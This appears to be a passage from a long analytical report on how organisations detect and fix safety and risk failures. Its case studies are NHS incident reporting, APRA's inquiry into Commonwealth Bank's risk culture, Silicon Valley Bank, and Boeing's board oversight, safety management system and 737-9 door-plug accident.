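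A hospital can also inflate this share by grading harm too low. Public Service Ombudsman's *Ombudsman launches investigation into duty of candour* (2026) describes a trust that classed an incident in which someone could have died as "low harm". That grade meant the trust did not have to tell the regulator, and it told the regulator only after the ombudsman intervened. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *The Nottingham Ockenden report (2026)* (2026) reports that reviews over more than a decade had raised concerns about harm grading and incident reporting in Nottingham's maternity care, but that improvements were often incomplete or did not last. An investigator should therefore use patients' notes to regrade a sample of reports.

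The time between an event and its report can show whether staff report routinely or wait for a complaint, but delays can only be compared within one system. The median delay was usually between 18 and 32 days in England's old database and is zero in the new one. The difference arose because trusts had been uploading reports in batches, not because staff became quicker. In early 2026, 79 per cent of trusts had a median delay of zero, and the others ranged from 1 to 20 days. An investigator could usefully ask the slowest trusts to explain their delays.

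Who files the reports also matters. Howell and colleagues found that doctors filed fewer reports than other staff but had about three times the odds of reporting a death. If a hospital's doctors report only deaths, its managers are probably not hearing about the smaller errors doctors see. The evidence is patchy because only 16 per cent of the English reports included the reporter's type of job.

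Whether anything changed after a report is the hardest thing to establish. In *A Qualitative Exploration of the Perspectives on Medication Error Among Healthcare Professionals*, one nurse who had reported errors once or twice never learned what the administration did about them. Staff who get no answer have little reason to report again. According to Mondaq's *Amos Report*, Baroness Amos's 2026 investigation of English maternity care found limited follow-up on actions and counted 895 recommendations from 2014 to 2025.

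An action can be marked as closed without the problem being fixed. Under England's previous rules for serious incidents, trusts had to meet targets for closing investigations. Patient Safety Learning's *Closing investigations* (2025) summarises interviews in six NHS organisations, which found that the emphasis on closure and levels of harm often got in the way of learning. An investigator can mark "remind staff to check the label" as complete in a minute, whereas if the action was to store two similar-looking drugs in separate cupboards, someone can check that they have been moved.

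The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework replaced those rules. NHS England introduced it in August 2022 and made it mandatory for all trusts from autumn 2023 (Couto and Welch, *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*, 2026). Trusts no longer have to investigate every harmful event and can choose a shorter review instead, so a fall in full investigations is not in itself a sign of neglect. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, found that staff liked the change, but that trusts had invested unevenly in it and many staff had not had the chance to learn the skills it requires (*Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift*, 2025).

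There is still no evidence that the framework has reduced harm. A national evaluation was due to end in summer 2025, but THIS Institute's *Evaluating the patient safety incident response framework* still lists it as in progress. More generally, *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a study of health staff in Australia and elsewhere, concludes from earlier research that current incident review processes do not effectively reduce preventable harm.

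### Confidential reporting and just culture

Aviation had to solve the problem of people being afraid to report mistakes before hospitals did. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

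The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by paying for a confidential reporting scheme and asking NASA to run it. The scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, opened in 1976. The FAA chose NASA because NASA has no power to punish pilots. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in reports, and NASA's analysts may phone them for details. The analysts then remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the sender, and put an anonymous version in a public database.

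Reporters also get some protection from penalties. A pilot who has broken a rule can avoid a fine or a suspended licence by proving that they filed a report within ten days, provided the breach was inadvertent and they had no other violation in the previous five years. The scheme does not protect anyone from the consequences of a crime or an accident. One drawback of its confidentiality is that nobody can ask the reporter new questions once the analysts have removed the names.

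The FAA's conditions are an early version of what safety specialists now call a just culture, in which the response to an error depends on the conduct behind it. A nurse who mistakes one vial for a near-identical one has made an honest error, and managers should not punish it. A nurse who skips the barcode check because the scanner is always broken has taken a risk, perhaps one the whole ward takes, and needs coaching and a working scanner. Someone who knowingly gives drugs while drunk is reckless, and discipline is appropriate. Mondaq's *Has The NHS “Just Culture” Pendulum Swung Too Far?*, a legal commentary, holds that only honest error should generally be free of personal sanctions.

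Critics object that managers can use this approach to avoid confronting bad conduct. The objection gained force in September 2026, when the Thirlwall Inquiry published *The Report* on events at the Countess of Chester Hospital. Lucy Letby, a nurse there, was by then serving life sentences for murdering seven babies in 2015 and 2016. Consultants had repeatedly warned senior managers that someone might be harming babies, but the managers did not contact the police until May 2017. The commentary draws a concern from the inquiry that parts of the NHS had become so intent on avoiding blame and finding system faults that they were reluctant to hold individuals to account.

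The usual reply is that a just culture never meant an absence of accountability, and that those managers misapplied it. The facts from Chester support this reply at least as well as the objection. According to Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, the consultants who spoke up were exposed to recrimination, so the hospital hardly had a blame-free culture. The inquiry also found that managers worried about the hospital's reputation. When they finally entered the deaths in the risk register, in July 2016, they scored the risk to reputation above the risk to patients.

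The incident reports could not replace listening to the consultants. Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report* recounts that staff did not record some sudden deteriorations and graded deaths too low, and that the board did not get the information it needed. Those failures would have mattered whatever had caused the deaths. But the critics are right that a process designed to learn from honest mistakes cannot handle a suspicion of deliberate harm. The hospital had no protocol for such a suspicion and needed a separate route to the police or another outside authority, with the same protection for anyone who used it.

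## Commonwealth Bank of Australia: rebuilding a risk culture under supervision

Staff at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia were good at reporting problems. The chief executive had encouraged them to do so since 2014 through a campaign called SpeakUP, and the number of risk issues staff identified rose by 24 per cent in 2016. Managers in focus groups said it felt safe to raise concerns. But the bank was slow to fix the problems staff reported, and left some of the most serious unresolved for years, until a regulator or journalist took an interest.

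Commonwealth Bank is Australia's largest financial institution, and by 2017 it had been through a series of scandals. It had charged customers for financial advice they never received, and its insurance arm had used an outdated definition of a heart attack. In August 2017 AUSTRAC, the government agency that polices money laundering, took the bank to court. Later that month the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, announced an inquiry into the bank's governance, accountability and culture.

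APRA appointed a panel of three to conduct the inquiry: John Laker, Jillian Broadbent and Graeme Samuel (APRA, 2018). Laker had chaired APRA, the bank's supervisor, until 2014, so his term covered the first part of the five years the panel examined.

### How the panel worked

*Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) describes about six months of work by a team from APRA and the consultancy Oliver Wyman. The team reviewed more than 10,000 documents, including board and committee papers, minutes, audit reports and e-mails. It interviewed over 90 current and former directors and staff, and held focus groups with about 110 randomly chosen middle managers. It also sent a 61-question survey to nearly 10,000 employees, of whom about 6,000 replied. The panel used case studies of recent incidents to follow particular decisions through the organisation.

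Using several sources helped the panel because the bank viewed itself so favourably. Directors and senior managers called its governance very effective, and some described the board's audit committee as "slick" and "world class". The committee's papers showed that its practice was well below that of other large banks. The panel's staff survey also found much more defensiveness when colleagues challenge each other than the bank's own surveys had, and this was the sharpest difference between them.

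The panel's inquiry was limited to non-financial risks, such as failed processes, broken rules and mistreated customers. The panel did not investigate the scandals forensically, and its standard of "better practice" came largely from Oliver Wyman's experts. It also knew about the scandals before it began, which makes it easy to find complacency in old papers. The strongest evidence is therefore what the bank's own auditors wrote before the lawsuit.

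### What the papers showed

In 2013, 2015 and 2016, the bank's internal auditors issued reports on its controls against money laundering that they graded "Red", the grade for the most serious weaknesses. In the second report, they wrote that the bank had made no progress on a problem from 2013 because nobody was responsible for it. In the third, they listed significant problems from both earlier reports that the bank had not fixed.

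Most members of the audit committee never read these reports. They received a summary, and few, if any, asked for more. The managers responsible for the problems did not routinely appear before the committee, and nobody told it how many serious issues were overdue. After discussing the second Red report in August 2015, the committee did not formally refer the matter to the board's risk committee. Some directors sat on both committees, which was meant to keep the risk committee informed of such matters. Yet money laundering did not reach the top of the operational risks reported to the risk committee until November 2016. Risk committee members who were not also on the audit committee did not recall receiving any Red reports.

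Laker and colleagues also drew conclusions from what board papers left out. The papers included customer satisfaction scores, on which the bank ranked first among its main rivals, but no figures on complaints. This omission is good evidence that the board lacked a clear view of complaints, since directors can hardly question numbers they have never seen. Minutes are weaker evidence of whether directors challenged executives, because a short entry may mean that little was said or that the secretary recorded little. The panel based its finding that directors did not challenge executives enough on interviews and the board's self-assessment.

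Audit data show that the time the bank took to resolve escalated serious issues rose from 200 to 275 days over three years. By October 2017, it had extended the deadline at least twice for more than a quarter of the high-rated issues still open from its worst audits. When auditors rechecked issues that business units had closed, they found that some of the original risk remained in 12 per cent of those closed in the first half of 2016 and 8 per cent of those closed in the second half.

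One case study follows a single set of weaknesses for more than six years. Managers learned of them in December 2011 but acted only after APRA required it a year later. A project to fix them ran from May 2013 to January 2015 and ended although the auditors had warned that there was too little evidence to close some issues. Work restarted only after a Red report in October 2015, and the bank did not confirm the fix until March 2018.

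The panel called this state of mind "chronic ease", the opposite of the chronic unease that industries such as nuclear power try to maintain. One interviewee said people at the bank assumed controls were satisfactory because losses had been low. APRA had criticised the bank in December 2015 for failing to identify, escalate and address significant operational risks effectively. The bank accepted several of the specific failings but rejected the general conclusion.

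In hospitals, a rising number of reports can be a healthy sign. The rise during Commonwealth Bank's SpeakUP campaign was probably also real progress in reporting, but interviewees said many of the additional reports described symptoms of the same few underlying problems. Staff found the volume in the database overwhelming, and some came to expect that nothing would happen. About 95 per cent of the most senior managers surveyed trusted the bank to protect them if they reported misconduct confidentially, compared with 68 per cent of middle managers.

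### Pay before and after the lawsuit

Since 2015 the bank had been able to cut anyone's bonus for poor risk management, but it seldom did so. In the 2015–16 financial year, 738 employees received the middling rating of "partially met" for managing risk, and 457 of them lost no pay, including everyone at general manager level or above. The bank cut the bonuses of the other 281, 207 of them by 10 per cent or less.

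Managers gave several reasons for not penalising anyone. In August 2016 a senior leader objected to punishing people for a Red audit when "no actual incident has occurred". A review of a failed project concluded that no person or team could be held accountable because the processes were too complex, according to the September 2017 minutes of the management committee on risk and pay. The committee decided to stop accepting complexity as an excuse.

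The clearest evidence about incentives comes from August 2017. Early that month, the board's pay committee planned moderate cuts that would have left the chief executive with a short-term bonus of about 85 per cent of fixed pay. After AUSTRAC announced its lawsuit, the board cut the short-term bonuses of the chief executive and every group executive to zero. Laker and colleagues found that, before the lawsuit made the problems public, the committee already had enough information about the money-laundering controls to justify a larger cut.

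### The plan and the people answerable for it

At the end of April 2018, the bank signed an enforceable undertaking, a formal promise that APRA could hold it to. Under the main terms, published in Commonwealth Bank (2018), the bank had to agree a plan with APRA within 60 days that answered each of the panel's 35 recommendations, with a timeline and a responsible executive for every action. It also had to appoint an independent reviewer, approved by APRA, to report to the regulator every three months.

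Naming executives was a response to unclear ownership, which the panel had found repeatedly. In 2006 the bank had introduced a system for recording the collateral behind its loans, and eight years later the system still had no business owner. The managers involved could not agree on one, so the chief executive eventually named two. Under the panel's principles, the head of a business answers for its risks even when specialists elsewhere do some of the work. The panel also wanted the bank to cut the pay of executives who failed to deliver the repair programme. It pointed to the bank's New Zealand subsidiary, where a general manager had lost a whole bonus after a risk failure and the chief executive and other leaders had also lost pay.

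APRA also penalised the bank by requiring it to hold an extra 1 billion Australian dollars of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The bank kept this money but could not use it to support more lending or pay dividends. The cost was modest for a bank of this size. When APRA released the last 500 million dollars, the bank's main capital ratio rose by 0.15 percentage points, according to Commonwealth Bank (2022). The requirement probably mattered more as a public sign that APRA was not yet satisfied.

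### What counted as proof

The independent reviewer was Promontory, a consultancy owned by IBM. Promontory's *Independent Review of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia’s Remedial Action Plan* (2019) divides the plan into 156 milestones, of which 54 were for designing changes, 55 for implementing them and 47 for embedding them.

The panel had recommended that the audit committee deal directly with the managers responsible for serious issues. In a hypothetical example, a new committee charter requiring those managers to attend meetings would show that the change had been designed, and their attendance would show that it had been implemented. To show that it was embedded, the bank might produce a year of minutes in which managers explained missed deadlines and directors refused some extensions.

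For each milestone, the bank sent Promontory a "closure pack" of evidence that the work was complete. Promontory read the pack and other documents, interviewed the people involved and decided whether the milestone was "complete and effective". A design met this standard if it was a sound basis for reaching the outcome the panel wanted. Some designs were rather general, so Promontory listed 24 whose details it would recheck once the bank had put them into practice.

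By the end of March 2019, Promontory had passed 31 designs and nine implementations. Another 29 packs were waiting for a full assessment. The bank had started work on seven of the 47 embedding milestones and finished none. Promontory still described the whole programme as on track, which meant the bank had delivered its packs on time or expected to. The bank could have met that standard for the first year even if its managers had not changed their habits at all, so the later milestones were a better test of whether they had.

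| Date | Progress | Extra capital required |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | APRA publishes the inquiry report and accepts the undertaking | A$1 billion |
| June 2018 | APRA approves the plan | A$1 billion |
| March 2019 | Promontory has passed 40 of 156 milestones | A$1 billion |
| Mid-2020 | About two-thirds passed | A$1 billion |
| November 2020 | APRA cites progress in carrying out the plan | A$500 million |
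| September 2021 | Bank completes the plan | A$500 million |
| September 2022 | APRA ends the requirement | None |

Promontory's assessments were favourable throughout. Hastie (2019), in *CBA on track to meet prudential inquiry requirements*, reported "solid progress" after 15 months, and Banking Day reported "strong progress" after two years, with the greatest hurdles still ahead. In November 2020, APRA halved the extra capital CBA had to hold (APRA, 2020), although Kavanagh, in *APRA cuts CBA’s capital add-on*, quotes the regulator's view that a substantial body of work remained to embed the changes fully.

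APRA set a higher standard for removing the second half of the capital requirement. Kavanagh's *CBA completes remedial action plan* reports Promontory's conclusions when the bank finished the plan in September 2021: directors and executives had improved how they oversaw and challenged non-financial risks, and it was clearer who owned which risk. But APRA kept the undertaking and the remaining 500 million dollars in place, and Commonwealth Bank (2021) said its task was now to demonstrate that the changes would last. APRA did further validation work of its own over the following year, then removed the rest of the requirement (APRA, 2022).

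This arrangement was stronger than a bank certifying itself, but Promontory was not fully independent. The bank had engaged it, and a bank representative checked drafts for factual errors, though Promontory kept the final say on its judgements. In 2015 New York's financial regulator had concluded that Promontory lacked independent judgement in its reports on another bank, Standard Chartered. APRA's own checks were therefore an important safeguard. Anyone could also test the verdict by repeating the panel's measurements, such as the share of serious audit issues with deadlines extended twice.

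Australia's communications regulator has since penalised the bank in 2023 for marketing e-mails that broke the law on spam, and again in 2024. These breaches were far less serious than failures to control money laundering, but the plan was supposed to prevent repeat offences after a warning. APRA evidently still thinks the method works. It imposed a similar programme on Westpac, another large Australian bank, after an investigation in 2020, and ended Westpac's extra capital requirement in October 2025, when it judged the programme complete (APRA 2025).

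### The four indicators

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published its four indicators in 2014, and they cover much of what the Australian panel later found.

| Indicator | What a supervisor looks for | Evidence at Commonwealth Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | Whether leaders behave as they tell others to | The chief executive's weekly e-mails celebrated customer satisfaction and rarely stressed risk management |
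| Accountability | Whether people know which risks they answer for, and face consequences | Nobody owned the money-laundering controls from end to end |
| Communication and challenge | Whether people can voice different views and test decisions | Executives seldom raised concerns about each other's businesses |
| Incentives | Whether pay and promotion support sound risk-taking | Most staff with a middling risk rating in 2015–16 lost no pay |

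The Board warned supervisors not to use the indicators as a checklist, because the indicators affect one another. At Commonwealth Bank, for example, executives who trusted each other's good intentions were slow to challenge a colleague and reluctant to cut anyone's bonus.

The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, organises its guide on governance and risk culture around the same four areas. It adds diversity to the area on communication and challenge because it considers directors with similar backgrounds less likely to question one another. The guide describes good practices that supervisors have seen at banks. It does not create new legal duties, and banks can meet its expectations in different ways depending on their size and business.

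### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, failed on 10 March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had criticised the board's oversight, the risk management and the preparations for a sudden loss of deposits. When the bank's models showed that rising interest rates would hurt its earnings, managers changed the assumptions. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

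As with hospital reports, a large number of findings can reflect diligent examiners as well as a poorly run bank. It is more useful to know how long each finding stays open and what consequences managers face for leaving it open. Commonwealth Bank's plan gave each action a deadline and a responsible executive, and the extra capital it had to hold gave the whole bank a reason to finish. Silicon Valley Bank's managers faced much weaker pressure to resolve their findings.

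The comparison is not entirely fair, because Commonwealth Bank was very profitable and had more than three years to complete its plan, while Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within days of announcing a loss. APRA had also been slow to act on its own criticism. Its chair told Commonwealth Bank's directors in December 2015 that the bank was "bureaucratic and arrogant", but APRA did not impose the extra capital requirement until more than two years later, after AUSTRAC had gone to court.

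### Should supervisors judge culture at all?

Many bankers and some regulators think supervisors should leave culture alone. They argue that examiners cannot see what people believe and may mark down a management style they dislike. A bank that knows its culture is being examined will, in their view, produce workshops, surveys and statements of values. Losses, breaches and harm to customers are easier to measure, so they think supervisors should punish bad outcomes and let each bank decide how to avoid them. The Federal Reserve moved in this direction in November 2025, when it told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to get distracted by paperwork and procedures.

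The supervision of Silicon Valley Bank gives this argument some support. Supervisors spent a lot of time on governance and process but did not act forcefully enough on the plain financial danger of rising interest rates. Even Laker and colleagues quote a warning from the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers and academics, that supervisors and regulators "cannot determine culture". They use it to argue that Commonwealth Bank had to change its culture itself.

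Supervisors reply that they can observe behaviour without determining culture. An examiner can find out whether a director asked for the Red audit report without knowing what the director was thinking. Supervisors also argue that outcomes reveal problems too late. Before the lawsuit, Commonwealth Bank had high profits, few large losses from operational failures and the best customer satisfaction scores among its main rivals. A supervisor who looked only at those results would have seen no reason to intervene, and the same results reassured the bank's own leaders.

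The supervisors have the stronger argument when they judge behaviour that leaves a record, such as overdue fixes and bonuses that never fall. Their argument is weaker when they judge broader qualities, such as whether a leader is "authentic" or an organisation "reflective", both of which the Australian panel also wanted. It is also hard to show that supervision of culture, rather than the lawsuit and public anger, changed Commonwealth Bank. The board had replaced its chair and begun to ask harder questions before the panel reported, and in June 2018 the bank agreed to pay A$700 million to settle AUSTRAC's case.

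## Boeing: board minutes, a written safety system and a missing work record

Commonwealth Bank had to open its files to its supervisor. Shareholders who suspect a board ignored a danger have much weaker powers, and may start with little more than the minutes of board meetings. In Delaware, whose law governs Boeing and many other large American companies, those minutes can determine whether a lawsuit goes ahead. Outsiders have also examined the documents of Boeing's company-wide safety system and the factory records of an aircraft that lost part of its fuselage in flight.

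### Blue Bell and the duty of oversight

Directors of a Delaware company have a duty of oversight, usually called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a way of learning about serious risks, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore its warnings. Poor judgement alone is not a breach, so these cases are hard for shareholders to win.

In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) lists the facts that mattered. The board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no procedure for managers to raise concerns about it. Managers had seen signs of possible contamination before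 the outbreak but never told the board, which got a one-sided picture. The minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety.

The directors argued that Blue Bell had followed food safety regulations and that managers briefed them regularly on operations. Strine (2019) rejected this defence in *Marchand v. Barnhill* because a company can comply with the regulations while its board has no system of its own for monitoring safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the central rule that a court may infer that directors did not act in good faith if shareholders plausibly allege that the board made no effort to stay informed about something "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation".

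The court was only deciding whether the case could proceed. At that stage a judge accepts the shareholders' well-supported allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in their favour. The directors had not yet had a chance to testify about any food safety discussions missing from the minutes.

### The 737 MAX lawsuit

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's shareholders obtained the board's papers and sued the directors on the company's behalf.

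Boeing's board papers had much the same gap as Blue Bell's. In *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig*, Zurn (2021) set out allegations that no board committee was specifically tasked with overseeing aircraft safety and that safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda. According to The D&O Diary (2021), the court held that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach, namely that the directors had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and that they ignored warning signs between the first crash and the second.

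Zurn allowed most of the case against the directors to continue but dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* reports. The case then settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. There was no trial, so no court heard the directors explain what they had discussed.

### What shareholders can see since 2025

Both lawsuits depended on Section 220 of Delaware's company law, which lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect a company's records. According to Cooley (2025), the courts had steadily widened this right from formal board papers to e-mails and text messages, some of them many years old. Delaware narrowed the right in March 2025.

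The law now has a fixed list of records that shareholders can request (Perkins Coie, 2025). They can still ask for minutes of board and committee meetings and for materials that directors received, but only if those materials relate to an action the board or a committee took (statute reproduced by Counsel Stack). A safety briefing that led to no decision might therefore fall outside the list. Companies may also black out anything unrelated to the shareholder's purpose.

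A court can order a company to produce more records in two situations (Goodwin, 2025). If the company lacks minutes or certain other core records, the court can order their "functional equivalent", which could include e-mails. Otherwise, the shareholder must show a compelling need for further records. Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025), one of whom helped to draft the amendments, add that the shareholder must prove by clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary.

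In one opinion published by the Delaware Courts, a judge used the new rule to grant a shareholder the equivalents of missing records. The company had not taken part in the case in good faith, so the judge accepted the shareholder's well-pleaded facts. The opinion is therefore a poor guide to how a court would rule if the company contested the case.

The exceptions give boards an incentive to keep very brief minutes, because a board that keeps none may have to hand over its e-mails and one that keeps brief minutes probably won't. Legal risk already gives directors a reason to be guarded. Under such rules, Columbia's investigators would have got the signed minutes much more easily than the engineers' e-mails.

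### The expert panel and the safety management system

The 737 MAX crashes also led Congress to order an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, convened a panel in March 2023. The panel's February 2024 report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, covers the company's written safety system and how well staff understood it.

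The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and the results of seven surveys by the company and two unions. It also held over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with staff at Boeing and the FAA. The Boeing interviewees ranged from production workers to senior executives and one director. Several panel members worked for the FAA, and one managed its office for Boeing certification, so the panel was better placed to judge Boeing than to judge the regulator.

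A safety management system is a formal, organisation-wide method of finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Boeing was not keen on a legal requirement to have one, and told the FAA in 2009 that it expected little benefit to its own safety and compliance. As part of a legal settlement in 2015, it promised to introduce a system, which the FAA accepted for Boeing's airliner division in 2020.

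The panel found that Boeing's written procedures reflected the international and American frameworks, but that many employees could not explain the system or its purpose. It described a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. The documents seemed to be written mainly to satisfy regulators, and they changed constantly. When Boeing revised its main safety manual between 2022 and 2023, the only description of the changes was "Major Rewrite", so employees would have had to compare the two versions to find out what was new.

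Boeing started a confidential reporting channel, Speak Up, in 2019. Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Telling a manager can work well if the manager responds, but these reports did not consistently enter the safety system, and the panel could not verify that anyone resolved them systematically. Managers could also end up investigating complaints from within their own reporting chain. As with hospital incidents, the number of Speak Up reports would therefore be a poor guide to how many problems staff had seen.

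Reorganisation did not always change how people worked. More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and the company had given them a separate management structure to protect their independence. Some of the engineers said they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The written procedures also still described the old structure. The panel thought the change had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

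Boeing's measurements were weak where they could have revealed these gaps. It counted how many employees had completed safety training but did not measure their competence. Product safety made up about 4 per cent of executives' annual bonus award for 2022. The panel was more positive about the training itself, which had become more practical each year, and about a scheme in which employees taught the system to their own work groups.

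This evidence is limited because the panel relied mainly on qualitative methods. A confidentiality agreement also kept Boeing's proprietary documents out of the report, so readers cannot check how the panel interpreted them. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. But a briefing seems more likely to make employees sound familiar with the safety system than confused by it, and the union surveys also found that many staff didn't know about the system.

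### The door plug

A month and a half before the panel reported, a Boeing 737-9 lost a door plug, a section that fills an opening in the fuselage, about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts were missing when the new aircraft left the factory. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reconstructs what happened at the factory in September 2023.

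| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Boeing staff find five faulty rivets beside the plug and ask the supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, to deal with them |
| 6 September | A Spirit contractor records the rivets as replaced; Boeing's inspectors find them "just painted over" |
| 17 September | An entry in a message tracker notes that any removal needs a written record first |
| 18 September | A 7 am entry has a mechanic opening the "door"; the plug is open by late morning |
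| 19 September | Someone closes the plug in the early evening; a photograph shows no bolts in the three visible positions |
| 20 September | An inspector signs off the job that included the rivet repair |

Under Boeing's rules, anyone who disturbed a part that had already passed inspection had to create a removal record. This record cancelled the earlier approval, listed the steps for restoring the part and who had to sign off each one, and required a final signature from a quality inspector. Nobody created one for the plug, so Boeing's production system still treated it as approved and untouched, and no inspector checked it after it was closed.

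The inspector who signed off the rivet repair on 20 September had to verify that every step had a signature, and every step did. She did not look at the aircraft, and by then the interior wall panels covered the plug. The reminder of 17 September was in the message tracker, which was not part of the aircraft's production records, and entries there did not trigger inspections.

The NTSB also could not establish who was involved, because the record was missing. Nobody it questioned said they knew who had opened or closed the plug. The door team had 24 members, and the one who usually opened plugs was on leave on both days. No member of the team was on duty when the plug was closed. Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days, so any footage was gone long before the accident.

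### Ten years of fixes to the same instruction

Boeing had known about problems with its removal records for at least ten years. The instruction on when to create one was more than 50 pages long, and more of it covered exceptions than when a record was needed. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. One executive told the NTSB that when people failed to follow it, the company tried to clarify it or add information, which made it more complex over time.

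Staff and auditors kept raising the subject. The instruction came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA from 2018 to 2023, nine of which Boeing disclosed itself. Employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about it between January 2019 and April 2024, some of them possibly after the accident. Boeing sent 12 alerts about it from 2020 to 2023, including a reminder to all employees less than two months before someone opened the plug. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrective actions, but unrecorded removals continued.

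Boeing's weakness, like Commonwealth Bank's, was in fixing problems rather than reporting them. Most of its corrective actions were revised documents, alerts or training sessions, which were easy to finish. An auditor would have learned more by choosing repairs that required removing a part and checking whether each had a removal record.

The NTSB emphasised the confusing instruction and the unstructured training. Both probably mattered, but they may not fully explain the missing record. Every door team member the NTSB interviewed had created removal records before, and the least experienced understood that removing hardware generally required one. The tracker entry of 17 September indicates that managers had discussed the need for a record. Whoever opened the plug may have been confused, in a hurry or from another team, but the evidence isn't enough to tell which.

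The NTSB was similarly cautious in judging Boeing's safety culture. None of the 15 production staff and managers it asked could explain what a safety management system was. Most felt comfortable taking concerns to their managers, but a few feared reprisals. The NTSB considered this sample too small and too mixed to support a conclusion, and planned a wider survey for October 2024. A seven-week strike disrupted that plan, and the NTSB then cancelled the survey because the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023. It instead recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel to review the safety culture.

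### What Boeing changed

By June 2024 Boeing had revised the instruction again and added training on when a removal record is necessary. Only people who have completed it can now start a record in the production system. This should improve the quality of the records, but it could also lead an untrained worker who is short of time to remove a part without creating one. New members of the door team must watch each task, do it with help and then do it ten times under supervision. If important work on an aircraft is unfinished, staff must now assess the risk and plan how to control it before the aircraft moves to the next position on the production line.

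The most reliable change is probably a new design for the plug. Extra retaining devices would hold it in place even without the bolts, and workers could not fit the interior wall panels until those devices were engaged. The bolts would hang from cords when removed, so anyone could see they were out. These protections would work even if nobody created a removal record. In May 2025 Boeing expected to start fitting the new design to production aircraft in 2026, once it was certified.

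In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations and promised to track each one to completion, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Because the FAA had also accepted Boeing's earlier fixes, there is reason to want more than a list of completed actions. FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged breaches at the factory in the year to September 2023 but did not mention the removal instruction in any of them. The NTSB named ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing cause of the accident. OPB (2025) reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in June 2025 that Boeing's new chief executive had made many safety improvements but that more was necessary.

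### What an empty record can prove

In the Blue Bell and 737 MAX cases, judges were willing to infer from gaps in the boards' records that directors had not overseen safety. The same reasoning would have led to a false conclusion at the factory, where someone had certainly removed the bolts but there was no record of the removal. How strongly a missing record suggests that an event didn't happen depends on how likely the event was to leave a record.

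Suppose an investigator examines the minutes of 100 board meetings, and directors discussed safety at 50 of them. If the secretary notes nine in ten of those discussions, the minutes of 55 meetings don't mention safety, and directors discussed it at only five of those. Silence is then strong evidence that they didn't discuss it. If the secretary notes only four in ten, the minutes of 80 meetings don't mention safety, and directors discussed it at 30 of those, so silence is weaker evidence. Reading more minutes by the same secretary doesn't solve this problem, because the same habit may explain every omission.

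An investigator can estimate how fully the secretary recorded discussions by checking how the minutes cover other subjects. If they give two pages to a debate about costs and nothing to safety, brief minute-taking is unlikely to explain the omission. If they give every subject one line, an investigator can learn very little from them about what directors said. Columbia's official minutes, for example, left out managers' discussion of the foam strike, which the recording of the meeting shows took place.

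Evidence that doesn't depend on how carefully the secretary took minutes is more useful still. Blue Bell had no food safety committee and no schedule for bringing the subject to the board, and a careless secretary could not have caused either gap. Nor could one have caused Boeing's lack of a safety committee. Boeing's board set up a temporary committee on aircraft design and development after the second crash, then a permanent safety committee in August 2019. This fits the shareholders' allegation that nobody on the board had the job before. It doesn't prove that directors never discussed safety, but it is much stronger evidence that they had no regular system for overseeing it.

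Whether a record exists also depends on who was supposed to make it. A company secretary takes minutes whether or not the directors do their job well, but the mechanic doing the work usually writes the removal record. Someone who skips the proper procedure is likely to skip the record too. Investigators then need evidence that the mechanic did not have to create. The NTSB used photographs, text messages, entry logs and marks that washers had left on the metal.

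According to the NTSB's report, a search of Boeing's production records in January 2024 found 62 earlier occasions when workers had opened or removed a door plug, all with the required removal record. But the search could only find documented openings, so it can't show how often workers opened a plug without recording it. Inspections of the 737-9s already in service were better evidence about the danger to passengers, and found the bolts in place on every aircraft inspected.

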